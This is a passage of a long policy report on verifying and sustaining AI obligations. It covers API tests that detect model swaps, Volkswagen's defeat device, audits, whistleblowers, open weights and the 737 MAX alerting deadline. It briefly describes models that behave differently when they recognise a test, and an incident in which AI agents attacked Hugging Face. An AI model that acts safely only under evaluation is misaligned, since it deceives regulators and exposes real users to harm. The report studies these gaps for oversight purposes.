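Anyone with an ordinary account can check a public AI service's usage limits by sending it forbidden requests and seeing whether it refuses. This costs little, and the regulator doesn't need the developer's help. The test doesn't show whether an auditor got access, and it shows little about whether the developer reports its incidents.

A test result also applies only to the model tested, which the developer can change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) observes that regulators assess compliance at the start and then assume the service keeps using the same model. The company may not intend a change. Three times in 2025, the chatbot Grok answered users on the social network X under altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a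 faulty update for the third.

Statistical tests can detect many changes to a deployed model from outside. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers from companies that host Meta's open-weight Llama models and compared them with answers from the weights Meta released. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 services gave a measurably different distribution of answers from the released weights. A host might have compressed the model to save money, fine-tuned it or added a hidden watermark.

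Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper test. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for each token that could come next. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because of the hardware and other customers' traffic, so the test repeats the request, averages each token's probability on a logarithmic scale, and measures how far the averages have moved since an earlier period. To judge whether the change could be due to chance, it randomly reassigns the readings to the two periods many times and counts how often this produces a difference at least as large as the real one.

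In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a finished model. Checking a service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 in open-weight models and none at the 19 services that OpenAI ran. They could not confirm the changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not share details. A regulator that can fine a company for ignoring its questions would be more likely to get an answer.

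This test needs the provider to reveal the probabilities, which only 23% of the services on a large marketplace did. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs only the text of the answers and aims to catch a provider that secretly sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. An auditor with a copy of the advertised model calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings, such as how much randomness it allows, tend to make all the answers more surprising or all of them less surprising. A substitute model produces some answers that still stand out after the auditor adjusts for this shift.

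With 200 requests, the test caught a provider that substituted 10% of its answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. The requests cost less than $0.16 and required a few minutes of computing. The test wrongly flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. Two older methods, including the one from Gao and colleagues, detected nothing in the main comparison, but TokenRhythm had adapted those methods and chosen the conditions.

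Under ordinary user settings, the new test missed a 10% substitution almost every time when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, from the developer's own platform. This matters because a company might plausibly use an older release to save money. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model, so for a closed model the regulator would need the developer's cooperation or a legal right to the weights.

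*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) compares later readings of a service with a baseline reading, an approach that may suit regulators better. A regulator could take the baseline on the day it finishes assessing a model, then repeat the reading every week for years.

All these tests show that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. The method from Chauvin and colleagues cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examines how one open-weight model can reach customers through different infrastructure, so a difference between two hosts does not prove that either is cheating. At a 5% false-positive rate, weekly checks of one honest service would also produce two or three false alarms a year. A regulator that gets a positive result therefore has good reason to repeat the test and demand an explanation,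 but weak grounds for a fine.

### Volkswagen and products that recognise a test

A regulator can test the right model and still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently during tests. Recent system cards from leading developers report signs that some models' output depends on clues that distinguish a test from ordinary use. For example, some models write in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial. A model that refuses a dangerous request because it looks like a test might comply when a real customer makes the same request.

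Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected official emissions tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

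The research that exposed Volkswagen began as an attempt to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, wanted to test cars sold in the United States because emissions limits were stricter there. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recount in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that the council gave their team at West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three European diesel cars sold in the country. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) reported the results.

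The team drove the cars around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco with portable equipment that measured the exhaust. It also tested the two Volkswagens in a laboratory belonging to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator. In the laboratory, both emitted about half the limit or less. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

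The researchers did the tests in spring 2013 and delivered their report in May 2014. That December, Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall. Regulators kept investigating and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted using the software. Every vehicle sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, so Volkswagen had a strong reason to answer. In January 2017, it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

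Regulators had reason to expect this kind of cheating. Carder and colleagues note that the EPA had sued Volkswagen over similar devices in the 1970s, in a case that settled for $120,000. Yet the EPA did not announce until September 2015 that its compliance programs would screen for them. Soon afterward, CARB ran an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg through non-standard test cycles and told the company that both behaved like the cars it had already admitted to rigging (CARB, 2015).

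For AI, the closest equivalent to the road test is to compare a model's behaviour in evaluations with its behaviour in logs of real use. If it refuses 99% of dangerous requests from evaluators but only 90% of similar requests from customers, the regulator has found a discrepancy that standard tests alone would not reveal. Regulators can also make the tests look more like real use, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) aims to do with prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. Carder and colleagues also suggested "surprise" driving cycles that regulators would refresh periodically. Changing the tests would help with AI too, because a model may be trained on a published test and learn to recognise it.

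The comparison with Volkswagen has limits. Volkswagen designed its software to cheat, whereas a language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so a regulator that finds a model behaving differently in tests and in use has not proved that the developer lied. Emissions are also much easier to measure than harmful answers. The West Virginia team could express a violation as a multiple of the limit, but people may disagree about whether an answer to a chemistry question was dangerous.

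### Access inside the company

With deeper access, a regulator can examine the model's weights, run it without its filters and inspect the systems that monitor customers. The EU's power to evaluate a model may extend this far. The regulator can then check whether published safety results are accurate and whether a safeguard is switched on. Model swaps also become easier to investigate, because an inspector can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights file and check that it matches that of the version the developer tested.

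This work needs scarce specialists, and every additional person with access to the weights increases the risk of theft. An inspection also shows only what was true that day, so a matching fingerprint does not prove that the developer will still be using the same file to answer customers' requests next month.

Cryptographers have developed ways to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. Chauvin and colleagues report that one method takes several minutes per proof for a fairly small model, which is far too slow for a busy service. A faster method exists, but it still depends on the provider's cooperation.

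Most other technical checks need that cooperation too. Ansari surveyed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial operation, but that readiness assumes the deployer cooperates. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that ran a model and wanted to deceive inspectors. Few regulators will face an opponent that strong, but the survey still gives reason to doubt that a tool that works with a willing company will also work against an unwilling one.

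### Incident reports and victims' accounts

A developer's incident reports omit any incidents it missed or concealed, but the victims may know about them. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July 2026 attack before OpenAI did. In the American fentanyl program, insurance claims revealed unsafe prescribing that the manufacturers' system had missed. AI regulators might similarly check developers' reports against cyber-insurance claims, police reports and complaints to consumer agencies.

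Two lists can also be used to estimate roughly how many incidents are on neither. Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in a year, victims report 30, and 12 are on both lists. The developer reported 12 of the victims' 30, or 40%. If it reported the same share of all incidents, the total is about 100. Together the lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are missing from both. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes the lists are independent, which is doubtful here because a spectacular incident is likely to appear on both. The true total would then be higher than the estimate.

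Cross-checking costs little once victims have somewhere to report, but it fails when they don't know that AI was involved. A person who loses money to a convincing fake phone call may not know that a model produced the voice, let alone which one. Even Hugging Face, a technology company, could not tell at first whose agents had attacked it. Cross-checking also works only for harms that have already happened, so it cannot reveal a dangerous weakness that nobody has exploited yet.

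### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor?

An outside audit can combine several of these sources and check all three kinds of obligation. Its reliability depends on the auditor's independence. The companies that signed the White House accord choose their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so stricter professional standards could bring it business. But the gap is real, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

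Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, then accepts a narrow assignment to test them and issues a favourable report. Each statement in the report might be true, but customers could mistake the report for a general endorsement, so readers need to know what the auditor left out.

Developers will probably pay for most audits, because otherwise taxpayers would have to. If the developer also chooses the auditor, an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to play down bad findings, and one on a one-year contract may feel this pressure every year. Boeing's designated inspectors had a similar conflict, because they worked for the company that wanted its aircraft delivered. Payment by the developer is less of a problem if somebody else chooses the auditor. For example, a regulator could assign one from an approved list and send the developer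 the bill.

The power to dismiss an auditor can matter as much as the power to choose one. American securities rules require a listed company to announce when its financial auditor resigns or is dismissed, and to disclose recent disagreements with the auditor. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer to replace a strict auditor quietly. The American rules also require an audit's lead partner to be replaced after five years, which reduces the risk that auditor and client become too friendly, though each new partner needs time to learn the business.

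Even an independent auditor can achieve little without access. An invited evaluator can produce uncomfortable findings, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request, but the developer can decline to invite one next time. For an obligation that has to last, the auditor needs a right to see logs, interview staff, test the model without its filters, and report the results to the regulator without the developer's approval.

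Auditors also need to repeat their checks. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a certification company, which combines a conventional audit of controls with quarterly tests of AI agents. Testing every quarter is sensible because these products change so quickly. But it could be expensive, and Desai warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford assurance designed for the largest ones.

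### Employees who speak to outsiders

Whistleblowers can reveal what other methods miss, including a deliberate decision to hide a breach. An employee may know that managers changed the definition of an incident to avoid reporting one, which a regulator couldn't learn from any sample of logs. Listening to whistleblowers takes few resources, and their information can concern any kind of obligation. But a regulator can't plan when one will come forward, and some will be mistaken or have a grievance. Whistleblowers also take a serious personal risk.

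A dispute at OpenAI shows how complicated that risk can be. At the start of October 2026, the company told CBS News that it had parted ways with three employees because an investigation confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). The three were safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

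ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the fired researchers rejected the company's account. Korbak said he was told, without further details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

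Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the company's rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator something it needs. A developer also has good reason to control sensitive information, because some of it could help a competitor or a hacker.

The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the researchers did wrong may decide it is safest to tell METR as little as possible.

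Existing law may not protect employees who speak to outside evaluators. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report concerns about catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, but it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients. A written agreement could reduce the uncertainty by stating which employees may speak to the evaluator and what they may share. It would also protect the company's secrets, because an employee who went beyond the agreement could not plausibly claim to have misunderstood it.

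## What happens to an obligation when the model, the company or the host changes?

A regulator can do little with evidence of a breach if it can't identify who owed the duty. By 2031, a model released in 2026 may have had a dozen updates and a new owner, and other companies may have built products on it without telling the developer.

### When a developer updates its own model

The EU AI Act does not define when an updated model becomes a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first stage of training, which gives it its general abilities. Anything the developer then does to the model, before or after release, counts as work on the same model. The duties to keep documentation current and assess systemic risk therefore continue through every update.

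This suits obligations that have to last, because a developer can't escape them by renaming its model. But even a big upgrade need not count as a new model. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by training Kimi K3 much further. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. On the Commission's reading, they are the same model. If K3 carries systemic risk, as a model of its size probably does, Moonshot would have to update its risk assessment but would not have to notify the Commission of a new model.

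The same reading extends the grace period for models released before August 2025, because the guidelines apply the August 2027 deadline to a model's whole lifecycle. A developer that keeps improving an old model can therefore get more time to comply than a competitor that trains a new one from scratch.

Further training can also bring new duties. If it takes a model's total training compute past 10^25 operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, so a later upgrade can bring the duties back.

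A different test applies to high-risk systems, which need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on what this means in practice. California's SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but gives no numerical test.

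Aviation law has more developed rules for design changes. Under section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, a manufacturer that changes an approved design must normally show that the change, and every part of the aircraft it affects, meets the rules in force when it applies for approval. The FAA can accept older rules if the change is not significant, or if the newer rules would add little safety or be impractical. When deciding whether a change is significant, the FAA must consider it together with earlier relevant changes, which makes it harder to redesign an aircraft through a series of small changes. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.

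That last test would work well for AI. A risk assessment based on a model being able to exploit a third of the software flaws in an evaluation is out of date once the model can exploit four-fifths of them, whatever the developer calls the new version. But old standards have survived for a long time despite the aviation rule. The 737 MAX is legally a change to a design that the FAA first approved in 1967.

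### When another company builds on the model

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure should apply a threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

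Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that this threshold applies only to anyone other than the original developer. The same extra training could therefore create a new model with a new provider if another company did it, but not if the original developer did.

Computing power is also a poor measure of danger. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, so a company could remove the safeguards and stay far below the threshold. The Commission could still find that the company had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, because the one-third threshold is only indicative. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) says it is unsettled when a fine-tuner becomes a provider, and suggests looking at how much the model's behaviour changes. The Commission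 had already published its threshold, but its guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Some modifications easily pass the EU threshold. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. According to Dataconomy, an employee later said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total computing power used to train it. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much computing power as the base model, or nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 is general enough to fall under the Act's rules, Cursor is its provider in the EU.

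Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but did not mention this in its launch materials, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. A regulator that relied on those materials would not have known to ask Moonshot about a fault inherited from Kimi.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, using a general-purpose model that another firm trained. The Act divides the duties roughly as follows, although the duties for high-risk systems like this one do not yet apply because of the July 2026 postponement.

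| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Original developer of the model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; with systemic risk, also manage risks and report serious incidents |
| Firm that fine-tunes the model slightly | None as a provider of the model |
| Firm that modifies it beyond the threshold | Document the changes and new training data; if the original carried systemic risk, meet all the duties for such models |
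| Seller of the ranking software | Assess the system before sale, monitor it and report serious incidents |
| Employer that uses the software | Follow the instructions, ensure human oversight and keep logs for at least six months |

These roles can change even if nobody changes the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that starts using an ordinary chatbot to reject job applicants could therefore take on a provider's duties. According to the law firm Freshfields, the chatbot's original provider must still supply information and cooperate unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

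Dividing duties this way makes sense because the employer knows how it uses the software and the developer knows how it trained the model. But the division leaves gaps over time. The seller must keep its technical documents for ten years, while the employer may delete its logs after six months, so an inquiry in year six could have a full description of the system but no record of what it did.

A developer can also pass all of its EU obligations for a model to a customer. If the developer clearly excludes the EU when supplying the model, and another company builds it into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider. The new provider may be much smaller than the developer and know little about how the developer trained the model.

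### When the developer is sold, goes bankrupt or retires the model

Drug law explicitly covers what happens to obligations when a drug's approval is sold. Under section 314.72 of the FDA's regulations, the old owner must tell the FDA that it has transferred its rights. The new owner must commit in writing to the agreements, promises and conditions in the application. It must also confirm that it has a complete copy of the file, including the required records, or ask the FDA for one. Obligations can survive even when the seller is bankrupt. Aegerion, which had pleaded guilty over its cholesterol drug Juxtapid, filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Amryt Pharma took the company over that September, and Juxtapid stayed on the market with an FDA-required safety program (REMS).

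AI laws are less clear about whether a developer's obligations pass to a buyer. If a buyer acquires a developer's shares, the developer still exists and owes what it owed before. If the buyer acquires only the model, the buyer's obligations are uncertain. SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a sufficiently large model, and a firm that only buys the weights has done neither. The EU Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A buyer that keeps selling the model under its own brand might well meet that definition, but the Act has no express rule making it responsible for the seller's earlier promises or for reports the seller failed to file.

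A rule that passes obligations to a model's new owner can be short. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 made anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a model its "large developer", with the duties of that status.

Bankruptcy makes record-keeping harder, because the staff who know where the records are lose their jobs. Article 18 of the EU Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18*, leaves each member state to decide how authorities will keep access to a high-risk system's documents if the provider goes bankrupt or closes, so the rules could differ across 27 countries. The Act has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. A foreign developer's EU representative keeps a copy of the documents, which could help, but the representative works for the developer and may not continue without pay.

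SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of published documents for five years, but it does not name anyone to keep it if the developer closes. If a developer goes bankrupt in the United States, a regulator can usually continue to enforce safety rules, but it generally has to wait with other creditors to collect a fine, which makes penalties less effective.

Retiring a hosted model ends most of its risks, since nobody can use it any more, but it can also destroy evidence. The EU's documentation rules require developers to describe the model but not to preserve its weights. If a victim comes forward three years later, investigators might be unable to run the model to see whether it repeats the behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists, but the promise does not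 cover bankruptcy.

### When anyone can download the weights

People who download open weights run the model without the filters and account checks of a hosted service. Its training may still make it refuse some requests, but users can retrain it until it stops refusing. With some models, retraining may be unnecessary. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in tests by US and British government evaluators.

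If the Commission asks for a recall, the provider can take down its download page and ask other sites to do the same. It cannot delete the files on other people's computers, and it usually has no list of who has them. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

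| Duty | What the developer can do after publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Documentation | Everything it could do for a hosted model |
| Incident reports | Report what it learns from victims, users and hosts, since it has no logs of other people's use |
| Warnings | Publish them, without knowing whether every user will see them |
| Audits | Open its training records; auditors can download the model themselves |
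| Usage limits | Rely on the model's training and the licence |
| Recall | Stop distributing the model, but not retrieve copies |

The table leaves out other companies that host the model. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.5 terabytes, so mainly organisations with a lot of computing equipment can run it, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. Most other users will need a host, which could filter their requests much as a developer does. But a law would have to require hosts to do this directly. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository remains the provider. And if only some hosts had to filter, customers who disliked the limits could move to one that didn't.

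The EU relaxes some duties for free and open-source models, partly because their developers have already made a lot of information public. Teichmann adds that the developer has given up control over how people use the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that models with systemic risk get no such exemption. Their developers must keep reducing risk for as long as the models are in use, but they can't change copies people have already downloaded. They can publish a safer version, though people who want the dangerous one have no reason to switch. Most of what developers can do to reduce the risk has to happen before release.

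### How far licences can limit use

A developer can also forbid harmful uses in the model's licence, but most do not. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive licences on 61.4% of the top 500 open-weight models and some form of use policy on about 21%. The most common permissive licence, Apache 2.0, grants such broad rights that a separate ban on certain uses would conflict with it.

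Licence restrictions often disappear as people pass a model on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited the licences of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When a model went into an application, its restrictive terms disappeared in 35.5% of cases because the application had a permissive licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 permissively labelled items from 15 major AI organisations and found that only 7 of the items included both the licence text and a copyright notice. A missing notice is harmless in itself but makes it harder to show which terms a user accepted.

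Public examples of a developer suing over a forbidden use are hard to find. The dispute over Cursor's Composer 2 was about credit, not safety. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, quoted by Willison (2026), requires very large commercial users to display the model's name prominently. Users noticed that Cursor had not mentioned Kimi, an omission its co-founder called "a miss". Moonshot responded by congratulating Cursor on the launch and saying that the company had access to Kimi through an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company.

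Moonshot had little reason to be stricter, since Cursor was giving its model valuable publicity. A regulator can't enforce the licence in the developer's place, because normally only the owner of the rights can sue. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled. And the risk of being sued for breach of contract is unlikely to deter a criminal who plans to break into a hospital's computers.

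Licences are more useful against large businesses. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use those agreements to require hosts to filter dangerous requests, and a host with that much revenue has money to lose if it breaks its agreement.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence can forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety and still count as open source, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular users. A licence with commercial limits like those in K3's would not count as open source.

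### Removing a capability before release

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights, because it could not guarantee any safeguard afterwards. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's account of this as unusually frank for a product launch.

According to Constantin, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 81% for the released model. The released model therefore failed twice as often, but it was still far more capable than K3. By Moonshot's own count, an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so an attacker who found K3.1 Pro too limited could use DeepSeek's model instead.

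Removing material from training is probably harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. A user who wants to restore the missing ability has to find suitable material and train the model on it, while a refusal only blocks something the model can already do. But a well-equipped group could still retrain the model, and Moonshot could not stop it. A regulator that wants this safeguard has to require and test it before release, while the developer can still change the model or keep the weights private.

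### The case for open weights

Open weights make some obligations easier to check, because a developer can secretly replace a hosted model but can't alter a file that other people have already downloaded. A researcher in 2031 could test the exact model that Moonshot released in 2026, without Moonshot's permission and even if the company no longer existed.

Open-weight models can help people investigate other companies' failures. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to decrypt the agents' files and reconstruct what they had done. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer", but open weights provide only partial transparency. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that a developer can publish a model's weights and still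 keep its training data and development history secret.

Open weights also make customers less dependent on one supplier. Businesses that relied on Claude Fable lost it when Anthropic shut it down in June 2026, while a business running an open model on its own servers could have kept using it. The following month, Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting open weights. OpenAI and Google signed days after it came out, but Anthropic did not (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). Depending on a single supplier is a real risk, though Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open weights because it sells the chips that people use to run these models.

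The same independence would make a justified recall harder to carry out. If a regulator found a serious danger in an open model that hospitals were running on their own servers, the regulator would have to find each hospital and persuade or order it to stop using the model.

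## How can obligations be loosened by lawmakers or by the companies themselves?

Lawmakers can postpone, narrow or repeal a duty, and a company can rewrite its own promises. Unlike compliance decay, these changes happen openly, but they can still leave the public less protected.

### The deadline for modern cockpit alerts

In December 2020, after the two fatal 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law that, from 27 December 2022, barred the FAA from approving a new airliner design unless its crew-alerting system met a modern standard. A system that meets the standard separates urgent warnings from cautions and advisories, and helps pilots decide which problem to deal with first. The 737's system dates from the 1960s and does not meet it.

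*Cantwell pushes to clear Boeing's final 737 Max models, with conditions* (Gates, 2022) reports that Congress never meant the rule in its 2020 law to apply to the MAX. The FAA had already approved the MAX 8 and MAX 9, and lawmakers assumed it would approve the MAX 7 and MAX 10 within two years. Approval took longer, partly because of the pandemic and partly because the same law made certification stricter and slower. By late 2022, Boeing had two models still awaiting approval, and only Congress could lift the deadline.

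Boeing had already avoided this upgrade in 2014, when it convinced the FAA that modernising the MAX's alerts would cost too much for too little benefit. Internal presentations that emerged during the congressional investigations show that the company also worried about delays and the cost to airlines of pilot training.

Much of the case for lifting the deadline was economic. Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, hinted that the company might cancel the remaining models, and the machinists' union warned Congress of job losses. AVweb's *MAX 10 Held Up Over Crew Alerting System* reports that Boeing estimated a full upgrade would cost $10 billion. Two technical experts critical of Boeing had proposed an upgrade they considered acceptably safe, which would likely have cost at least $1 billion, but The Columbian reports that it failed to gain support.

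Boeing's supporters also made a safety argument. The Air Line Pilots Association told lawmakers privately that giving Boeing more time was less risky than enforcing the deadline, according to Aviation Week's *ALPA Supports Common Boeing 737 MAX Flight Deck*. The union wanted all MAX models to keep the same cockpit, which matters because one pilot may fly several of them. A person familiar with Boeing's position noted that the previous generation of 737 had less than one fatal accident per 10 million flights, and that the MAX had made more than a million flights since returning to service.

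The second figure is weak evidence. An aircraft that averaged one fatal crash per million flights, ten times the older 737's rate, would still have about a 37% chance of completing a million flights without one. The older model's record is much stronger evidence, but an average over millions of routine flights is a poor measure of how well the alerts work in an emergency.

Opponents focused on emergencies. The union for American Airlines' pilots wanted modern alerts on the new models. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, said from experience that "the startle effect is real and it is huge", so crews need the best alerts available (Corporate Crime Reporter's *Senator Cantwell and Democrats Reject Boeing Families’ Plea*). The engineer Joe Jacobsen later told the Senate that, by his count, the old standard had contributed to eight fatal crashes of Boeing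 aircraft and 885 deaths since 1996 (Jacobsen (2024), in *Jacobsen Testimony*).

Boeing acknowledged that a failure of the alerting system had played a part in five fatal 737 crashes, and its defender said the company had fixed the specific fault each time. Those fixes were real improvements, but each came after people had died, and a modern alerting system is supposed to help with failures that nobody has seen yet.

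Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in the second MAX crash, said of the lawmakers that "their memory is fading again from the blood of the victims". Some Republicans wanted to extend the deadline without conditions. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed lifting it in return for safety improvements to every MAX. Congress put her condition into a year-end spending bill that became law on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline took effect.

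Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the alerting rule now exempts any design whose maker applied for approval before 27 December 2020, which covers the MAX 7 and MAX 10. In return, every MAX must have two improvements, at Boeing's expense. One is an enhanced system for checking the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which a faulty sensor misread in both crashes. The other is a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, since a false stall warning distracted both crews throughout their flights.

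Congress got less from Boeing than this suggests. European and Canadian regulators had already said they would require the same two improvements, so Boeing had to develop them anyway, and it had agreed to offer them to other airlines as an option. The American law made them compulsory for US airlines and settled who would pay.

### What has happened to the retrofits since

The law counts its deadlines from the day the FAA approved the MAX 10. Boeing did not expect approval before late 2023, and it came on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). New MAX aircraft therefore need the improvements from October 2027, and nobody may fly a MAX without them after October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash.

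This was a poor starting point because each delay to the MAX 10 also delayed the safety work on aircraft already carrying passengers. If Boeing had cancelled the model, the time limit would never have started to run. Congress had a practical reason to wait, since the FAA had to approve the new equipment before airlines could install it, but Congress could have added a final date that applied whatever happened to the MAX 10.

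The equipment looks useful. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each sensor is working properly. Just after takeoff, for example, a working sensor should swing down to near zero. If it doesn't, the software blocks the reading or substitutes a default value, and tells the pilots which sensor has failed. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every past sensor failure. That is encouraging, but the engineers presumably knew a good deal about those failures when they designed the monitors, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of failure.

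The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) says the agency will monitor whether Boeing gets instructions to airlines in time, and then whether the airlines do the work. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* told airlines to expect instructions for the new hardware only after the MAX 10's approval, so most of the work on existing aircraft remains to be done. Boeing had delivered more than 2,300 MAX aircraft worldwide by the end of June 2026. Modifying that many in three years would require finishing more than 60 a month, although the FAA's plan covers only US-registered aircraft.

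The FAA approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026 after requiring changes that included an updated alerting system (FAA (2026)). *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* (Johnsson and Ostrower (2026)) reported on 4 December that the first delivery was imminent.

The 2029 deadline is strict because unmodified aircraft can't fly after it. But the 2022 deadline was also strict, and its severity helped Boeing argue for relief. If US airlines still have hundreds of unmodified aircraft in the summer of 2029, they will probably ask Congress for more time. Lawmakers should at least have warning, because the 2022 law requires the FAA to brief them on the retrofits every quarter.

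### Europe's postponement of its high-risk duties

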